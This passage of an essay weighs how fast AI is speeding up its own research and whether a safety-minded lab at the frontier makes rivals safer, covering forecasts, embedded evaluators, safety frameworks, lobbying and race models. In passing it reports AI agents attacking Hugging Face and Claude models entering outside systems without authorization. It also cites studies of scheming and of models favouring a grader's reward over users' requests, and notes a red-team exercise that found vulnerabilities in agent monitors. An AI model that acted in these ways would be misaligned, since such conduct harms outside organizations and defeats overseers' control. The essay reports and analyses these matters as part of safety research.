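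The company's own figures also get smaller as they get closer to measuring overall progress. The largest in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* comes from a narrow task in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much. METR's figure for the models themselves is about two.

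### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, gives the company's own estimates of how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main estimates. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25%).

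Uneven success matters because the work left to people can limit total output, even when AI does the rest almost instantly. Suppose agents did 46% of all research work instantly, while people did the other 54% at their old speed. Total output would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.85. This isn't an estimate of what happened at OpenAI, because its 46% covers only one class of task and agents can also speed up work that they don't finish alone.

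In September, OpenAI had warned in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of coding and experiments. Experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, but available compute had also grown substantially, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

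Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

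Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Things may have changed in those weeks, or he may have been using the broad definition, which counts any useful AI help with building the next model. The lab's leaders also have reasons not to sound slower than Anthropic and OpenAI. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, but it can no longer be taken as the company's settled view.

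### Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

If each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster, progress could soon be too fast for people to keep up with. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each round of improvement adds. Suppose that a month's worth of progress makes AI useful enough to add another half month's worth, which adds a quarter, and so on. The total is two months' worth, so progress settles at twice the old speed. If each round added slightly more than the one before, there would be no such limit. A measured speed of about twice the old rate is compatible with either kind of loop, and one year of noisy data isn't enough to tell which kind Anthropic has.

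In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies this loop, took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research. He took it as only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI reaches superintelligence. Better models had added more research labor than he expected, and that labor had roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute for experiments. This rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. But he had always found it more plausible that compute would become a problem later, and it could still do so.

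Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the most important finding for anyone who believes the next few years will decide how AI turns out, but it is also one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects the loop to weaken considerably, a view he calls "lossy self-improvement". AI is superhuman at some things, such as mathematics, but still weak at intuition and creativity, and organizations have to decide who gets computing power and which projects to run. Speeding up the work AI is good at doesn't speed up the rest. Lambert would also expect a takeoff to bring compounding efficiency gains that make models radically smaller and cheaper,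 and he points out that nobody has seen these. He writes that people at the leading companies were right about AI earlier than almost anyone, but that this doesn't make them right about what comes next.

Lambert wrote this in September, before METR's assessment. A doubling of progress at Anthropic is evidence against the idea that human bottlenecks were already cancelling out most of AI's help, but much weaker evidence against his main prediction, which is about future returns. METR found that AI could not yet make major advances by itself in the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers had noticed "signs of life".

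Anthropic has tested whether one of the weak areas, research judgment, is catching up. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic selected moments when the human had chosen badly, the test can't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The increase between the two models is more informative than either score, and it suggests that research judgment can improve along with other abilities.

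### How dated forecasts have done

Confident predictions about AI are common, and people tend to remember the ones that support their case. The forecasts below come from optimists, skeptics and professional forecasters, and each included a date or a number.

Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters in 2021 to predict scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and described the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) introduced a different measure, the length of task that a model could complete half the time. METR calculated it by timing people on 170 tasks and recording how often AI agents succeeded at them. That length had been doubling about every seven months. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could then manage tasks of about an hour and a half, so the trend pointed to about five hours a year later.

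The same month, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI doubles the pace of a leading company's algorithmic progress by the end of 2026 and superintelligence follows a year later. That fall, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. But according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

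| Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters: best MATH score of 12.7% by mid-2022 | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Experts: AI would cut developers' time on tasks by 38–39% in a 2025 trial | Tasks took 19% longer | Too fast |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | More than 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Too fast |
| METR's trend: tasks of about 5 hours by early 2026 | About 12 hours | Too slow |
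| *AI 2027*: algorithmic progress doubled by late 2026 | Two to three times as fast at Anthropic, on Cotra's estimate | Slightly slow so far |
| OpenAI: a research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI says it reached the goal | On time, by its own measure |
| Greenblatt: a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 | About 1.7, if AI caused 80% of METR's 1.9 | Too slow |

Amodei's forecast did not come true by its date, even at Anthropic, where AI use was far above average. But Claude had written only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025, and its share then rose so much that someone who had expected little change would have been further off than Amodei.

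The 2025 trial deserves more weight than most of the others because it was a controlled experiment, in which METR let experienced developers use AI on some tasks and not on others. The developers expected to finish 24% faster with AI, according to 3Blue1Brown's summary of METR's work. The result is now old, and METR had trouble repeating the study. METR (2026) explained in a February update that it was missing tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so its newer estimates were probably a lower bound on the benefit. Still, the trial showed that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is speeding them up at all, which is a good reason to be wary of staff polls.

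In early 2026, *AI 2027*'s authors found that progress in 2025 had run at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's speed, but by November Mowshowitz was writing that progress was several months ahead of it. The scenario's most important predictions, that AI will take over research and then surpass people at nearly everything, can't be checked until 2027. These are the predictions people disagree about, and they could be wrong even if the earlier ones are right.

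Seven forecasts are too few for a reliable average, and well-known forecasts are not a random sample. These forecasters tended to underestimate what models could do on tests and overestimate how quickly AI would change ordinary work. Greenblatt is an exception, since his forecast was about research inside AI companies and he expected slower progress than occurred. The record doesn't support assuming that short timelines always slip, and it gives little support for planning a career or a company around one particular year.

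Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models have reached the top of many existing tests, and harder tests take longer to build, so measurement will not make the next round of forecasts easier to judge.

### Would the outcome be hard to reverse?

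Almost none of this evidence helps show whether the outcome would be permanent. Extinction would be, and a takeover by AI systems that people could not dislodge probably would be too. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could also let an institution preserve its values for an extremely long time. Human rulers die and their successors change course, but an institution could store exact copies of the AI systems that enforce its goals and use them to replace any that drifted. The argument is about what would be technically possible, and it leaves open whether anyone will do this and whether the chance to prevent it will end before 2030.

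In September 2026, Amodei gave one of the few dated warnings about harm. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (by March to September 2027), a swarm of AI agents about as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expected AI's capacity for damage to keep growing after that period. Such an attack would be a disaster, but the world could recover from it, and it might frighten governments into acting. It would therefore show that AI had become dangerous quickly, but not that the outcome was settled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July 2026 models were low.

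*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, gives a reason to expect more time. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on the abilities of models. A hospital has to change its procedures and a court has to decide who is liable, and a model's higher benchmark score doesn't speed up either process. Laboratory science shows a similar lag. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the lab.

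If AI's effects arrive only as fast as institutions adopt it, there will be many chances to notice and correct mistakes, and no single two-year period is likely to settle everything. This is a good argument about institutions such as hospitals and courts, but it is weaker against the danger that worries Hubinger and Marks, because an AI system could escape its developers' control without being widely adopted. AI research also happens inside a few companies that have adopted their own tools very quickly. How decisive the next few years are therefore depends partly on the danger being considered. Loss of control could come soon after AI research speeds up, while most economic and social effects would take longer.

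The remaining claim, that people acting now can change what happens, has better support in the short run. According to OpenAI, people there still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic describes the human role as narrowing at each step of development, with the choice of problems among the last parts to remain. If that continues, the people who now make those choices will have less to decide in two or three years, which is a reason to care about what they do before then. How they use that time also matters, but the public knows less about it than it might have. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion.

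The same people also help determine how short the window is. AI companies choose how much compute to devote to automating their own research and when to use a new model to help develop the next one. Forecasts of full automation in 2027 assume that the companies will carry on roughly as they are. OpenAI writes that the benefits of automated research do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement. An employee of a frontier company who treats the date as fixed may be overlooking something they are unusually well placed to change.

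## Does leading the field let a company make its rivals safer?

Because its rivals will also build dangerous systems, a frontier company has to do more than build its own models carefully for the endgame argument to work. Much depends on whether it can change how its rivals behave, and Amodei's "race to the top" is an account of how it could.

In November 2026, Amodei described how Anthropic can make its rivals safer. It publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt. Its responsible practices also attract good researchers, and Amodei asks candidates who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, rivals become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes analyses of the risks to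 help the public oversee the industry, and it lobbies for rules that would bind every company.

Amodei does not mean a rush to build safe AI first, and he admits that leading strengthens a company's influence on its rivals but also speeds up the field. Anthropic has sometimes put it more crudely. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic had commented "you can't do safety from second place" after a White House agreement on AI safety. If that were true, the company could never ease off without giving up its purpose. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and his November essay contradicts the comment by accepting that a company in second place can still make others safer.

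The claim about recruits is hard to check. Amodei calls the practice "X" and names no rival that changed its mind, and the people who could confirm it work for his competitors. The claim is plausible, because the best researchers have several offers and many of them worry about safety. But candidates can only favor a company for practices they know about. They can read its safety policy before accepting a job, but they may never hear that it held back a model for a month. So if Amodei is right about recruits, we would expect rivals to copy visible practices first.

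### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic gave another reason for working at the frontier in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers would also need to study how the problems and methods changed as models grew. The company acknowledged a difficult trade-off, because research done for safety could also bring dangerous technology closer.

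The claim that some safety research requires frontier models has held up well. Nobody could have used the models of 2023 to study a swarm of agents attacking Hugging Face. But this shows only that safety researchers need access to frontier models, which they could have without a safety-minded company building them.

Outside testers have had some access to AI models for years. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, it reported giving outside testers early versions of o3 and named the American and British government institutes among the groups it worked with. METR has also studied models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' help, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. This was possible because anyone can download those models.

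Some of this work goes beyond testing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint projects with OpenAI, in which Apollo stress-tested training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly working against their developers. They also found that as reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, went on, models increasingly favored what a grader would reward over what users had asked for. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models (OpenAI, 2025), so a frontier company can also learn something about a rival's systems from outside.

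For most of this period, though, outsiders saw little of how companies built and used their models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators often received a model only shortly before its release. A model could do serious damage inside the company long before then, for instance by sabotaging its successor's training. The risk also depends on whether the company monitors its agents properly, which nobody can learn by questioning the finished model. According to Apollo, testing shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

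Companies can fix much of this by giving outsiders access to their models and safety systems. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

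Outside researchers can't decide how a company trains its next model. A researcher at Anthropic who finds a flaw in a training method can persuade a colleague to change it that week, while an outside researcher has to persuade a company that may not want to listen. The company can also withdraw an outsider's access at any time. These are real advantages of having a safety-minded company at the frontier, but they don't show that safety research would otherwise be impossible. And if a rival gave its own safety staff the same freedom, the research claim alone would not justify adding another competitor.

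### Safety methods and safety frameworks

At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, Amodei gave constitutional AI as an example of Anthropic's contributions. The method trains a model to follow a set of written principles, which he said lets a company tell Congress what those principles are. Anthropic published it in December 2022. Two years later OpenAI described "deliberative alignment", which teaches models the text of the company's safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before answering. The methods are similar, but that doesn't prove that Anthropic's market position influenced OpenAI. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, had published the basic technique for training models on human preferences in 2017, and the whole industry adopted it. Good methods spread because they are useful, and a university or nonprofit can publish them too.

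Written safety frameworks are a better test, because a company gains less from them directly. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic also promised to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. Other companies followed with their own frameworks.

| Company | Date of framework | Time after Anthropic | Other pressure |
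|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 months | Britain had asked companies for safety policies before its November summit |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 months | Companies were about to make joint commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (a draft) | February 2025 | 17 months | The Seoul commitments had set a deadline that month |

Anthropic published its policy first, and it probably influenced the form of the others. But sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February, and several published theirs just in time. OpenAI had already announced in October 2023 that it was writing a policy of this kind, about five weeks after Anthropic's appeared. ARC Evals, the nonprofit that became METR, supplied much of the idea, helped Anthropic develop its policy, and promoted the approach to other companies.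 Anthropic then showed that a company would accept such a policy, and governments got the reluctant companies to sign up.

Anthropic was not the leading company in September 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 was generally considered the strongest model, and ChatGPT had far more users than Claude. This is good evidence for Amodei's view that a company can start a race to the top without leading the field. It also makes it harder to argue that Anthropic has to lead to influence anyone.

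### Who followed Anthropic on embedded evaluators?

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", an arrangement he compared to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, examine how it trained its models, and test the resulting models. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), they would have offices, badges and company laptops.

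This time rivals responded much faster. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with Amodei's essay within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on September 12 that employee-like access was "a great idea, and we will do the same". Within a week the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also posted statements. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed all five executives' statements.

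Keeping the promise took longer. On October 15, about five weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team has six people. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* a pilot with the research organizations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

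OpenAI agreed to give the evaluators a lot of access. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within it. Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models and training data. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports restrictions that no ordinary employee would face. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.

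OpenAI's pilot falls short of what the open letter asked for, which was access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations. It also falls short of what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends, which is continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI for running the pilot at all and for its choice of partners, but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

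OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. This exchange shows how the press can take part in the race to the top, because Altman's public promise gave reporters something to compare the program with. It is unclear whether this scrutiny will widen access. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported concern among Nightingale's researchers that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

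Anthropic also controls what the public learns, and it heavily redacted METR's November assessment. The open letter accepts redactions that protect intellectual property or public safety, but only for a limited time, and readers can't tell whether every cut qualified. By contrast, METR reported that redactions had mostly not affected its conclusions in that spring's pilot with four companies. The two reviews covered different subjects, and research methods may be more sensitive than evidence about misbehaving models. Still, Anthropic, which set the example, has not yet shown that evaluators can publish most of what matters.

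Anthropic's example was also far from the only pressure on its rivals. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Coxon had resigned four days before Altman's post. Altman wrote that pacing had already been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Google DeepMind was trying another form of outside testing before Amodei's essay appeared. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described a pilot that used cryptographically secure environments.

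Amodei believes companies respond to what talented people care about. Coxon, who resigned, later complained that companies talk about slowing down to keep worried employees from leaving. Both may be describing the same pressure. If so, staff can exert it by resigning as well as by choosing a safer employer, and companies can relieve it by promising changes before they make any.

On September 29, Amodei, Musk and executives of OpenAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: monitoring models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its pilot as meeting the accord but did not mention Altman's earlier,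 stronger promise.

Even so, this is the best recent evidence for the race to the top. Altman adopted Amodei's specific proposal and even his wording, and 17 days later the accord included outside evaluators. Anthropic probably determined what OpenAI promised and when, and the incidents made it awkward for OpenAI to refuse. But Anthropic could not control how much OpenAI would let the evaluators see.

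### Have rivals copied the restraint?

Critics of the race to the top reply that rivals copy Anthropic's documents more readily than its restraint. One of the earliest cases supports them. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the race started anyway. A defender could fairly object that the delay could not have set an example, because hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew about the unreleased model. But restraint is often invisible to outsiders, which is a problem for any argument that depends on rivals noticing it.

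A framework doesn't guarantee caution inside the company that wrote it either. OpenAI had adopted one more than two years before its models attacked outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. Mascellino reports four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, despite Anthropic's framework. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, the part of its policy that would have restrained it most.

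In his reply to Calvin, Amodei argued that Anthropic's sacrifices far outweigh the complaints. He pointed to its strict safeguards against biological weapons, its delay in releasing Claude Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that such choices came at substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. They are good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but much weaker evidence that its rivals will. For example, Anthropic has also supported export controls on AI chips, but Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI has stopped supporting them.

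Competition gives companies a reason to copy a rival's safety documents but not its restraint. If Anthropic attracts researchers by publishing a safety policy, OpenAI can easily publish its own and win some of them back. If Anthropic delays a model, OpenAI can win its customers by not delaying. Amodei seems to recognize this in his plan for pacing. Anthropic took on embedded evaluators alone, but he leaves limits on the speed of progress to agreements among companies and then among governments.

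His best answer to the critics is that the documents have to come first. Companies will not agree to slow down unless they can check that their rivals are doing the same, and he describes embedded evaluators as the key step in verifying such commitments. If he is right, a pilot that looks disappointing today could make restraint possible next year. For that, evaluators would need enough access to notice a broken commitment, and their findings would have to affect what the company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about development.

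This affects how much acceleration the race to the top can justify. In the earlier invented example, a company that was never first but cut its rivals' risk from 20% to 18% could add as much as 2 points of risk without increasing the overall risk. That assumed its rivals would otherwise have stayed at 20%. If incidents and government pressure would have brought them down to 19% anyway, the company can take credit for only 1 point. Getting rivals to adopt a reform sooner also counts, particularly if time is short. Starting inspections a year earlier would cover half of a two-year window, if the inspections worked.

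### What has Anthropic done with its influence on lawmakers?

A law can bind companies that would never follow Anthropic voluntarily. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* gives an outsider's summary of the company's strategy, which begins with staying at the frontier so that Anthropic reliably has "a seat at the table" in AI policy. A seat is useful only if the company asks for the right policies, and its record on that is mixed.

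In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic asked legislators to limit the state's power to penalize companies before any harm had occurred and to drop a proposed new regulator. Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, which weakened the bill, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

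Anthropic has a better claim to credit for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so it made compulsory a practice that Anthropic had adopted voluntarily about two years earlier. Amodei told Calvin that the company played a key role when supporting regulation was politically dangerous, and that it had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. The law also drew on the work of an expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, so Anthropic's support was one influence among several. But public support from a large AI company made it harder for others to argue that the industry could not operate under regulation.

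By June 2026 Anthropic wanted much stronger regulation. Amodei wrote that transparency laws and export controls, which had "felt like all that was possible", were not enough. He now wanted the government to require testing for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder reports that under the proposal an agency could block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. The rules would cover only developers of the most capable models, including Anthropic.

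The White House accord created no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Basu describes the accord as self-regulation in place of tougher rules. The race to the top faces this danger more generally, because when companies adopt a safety practice voluntarily, officials who don't want to regulate can cite it as proof that they don't need to. However, the accord does leave room for later laws.

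Anthropic drew more criticism that autumn, when a draft federal bill it had privately shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act. The draft would have overridden so much state law that he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin objected that some of its language seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems, while the federal government would have had to meet an enormously high bar to block one itself.

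Companies understandably prefer one national law to fifty different ones, and a good national law could also be better for safety. In 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws but accepted that a federal transparency standard might eventually replace them, so Anthropic's support for preemption in 2026 was not a simple reversal. The more important question is how much protection Anthropic was willing to give up in exchange, and Calvin's criticism on that point is serious.

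Calvin also criticized a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from that explanation. Lawmakers rely on frontier companies to explain incidents that few others can investigate, so a reassuring explanation can do harm even when the company publicly supports regulation. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled both the letter and the draft better, but defended its overall record.

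A month after the exchange with Calvin, he proposed principles for a law that would include embedded evaluators, mandatory testing and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. These measures would restrain Anthropic's rivals in ways that its example has not, and would restrain Anthropic too. But lawmakers will settle the details partly in private negotiations, as they were doing when the draft leaked. If Congress replaced state laws with weaker federal rules, Anthropic's influence could leave its rivals freer than before, even though it had asked for regulation.

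## Does a safety-minded company at the front speed up the race?

Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, so he and his critics disagree mainly about how much. Speed adds risk partly because each generation of AI can help with safety research only until the next one replaces it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies develop AI twice as fast, researchers get half as long with each generation and know less about safety when AI reaches each new level of ability. A new competitor might also make the others more careless, an effect researchers have been modeling since at least 2013.

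### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

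A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility to that rival's victory. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Teams are less tempted to cut corners when the maximum ability, μ, is large, because they then usually differ so much in ability that giving up some safety seldom changes who wins.

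Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than losing to an equally safe rival, so it gains ε*se*/μ on average. But it wins one time in *n*, and its project is now more dangerous when it does, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens when

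*s* = μ / (*en*),

or they choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

More teams therefore mean less safety. A team that expects to win one time in five can be harmed by its own recklessness only when it wins, but being slightly faster helps it as much as before. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ set to 2.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
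|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk here because it lets teams see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak gives up safety to stay in the race. When every team's ability is public, the best team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second-best team divided by *e*. If it chose a higher level, the second-best team could overtake it by cutting corners. With an *e* of 1 and a lead of only 0.1, the best team's safety level is also 0.1.

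Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If μ is 5, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own ability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Public information can also be safer than private information when both μ and *e* are low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own ability and 67% if they all know one another's abilities. More hostility never lowers the risk in this model.

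If a safety-minded company believes that a rival's victory would be catastrophic, its *e* is close to 1. The belief that led it to join the race then also gives it the strongest reason to cut corners on safety.

### How later models change the results

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two countries in which luck also affects the result. When abilities are public, countries that discover they are far apart compete less, but countries that discover they are close drastically reduce safety to win. Public information is still safer than each country knowing only its own ability, unless small leads nearly always decide the winner.

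The missile race of the late 1950s shows how secrecy can speed up a race. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. If AI companies overestimate one another in the same way, credible information about their rivals' progress could calm them down.

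*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines when countries use a dangerous technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. A country that is behind but fairly capable, and very hostile to the leader, cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. The shared risk falls if that country catches up, so a close race is safer than one with a clear leader, the reverse of the 2013 model's result when abilities are public. But a country that is behind and only moderately hostile, or too weak, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

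One experiment gives some support to the idea that developers who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. The players had far less at stake than a company does, so the result shows only that the tendency exists. But if frontier companies share it, Anthropic's lead could make OpenAI less careful, even if it lets Anthropic be more careful.

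Stafford and his coauthors also found that making a risky technology safer can backfire if countries then use it when they would otherwise have held back. Training on human preferences may be a commercial example, because it made language models less likely to offend people and much easier to sell.

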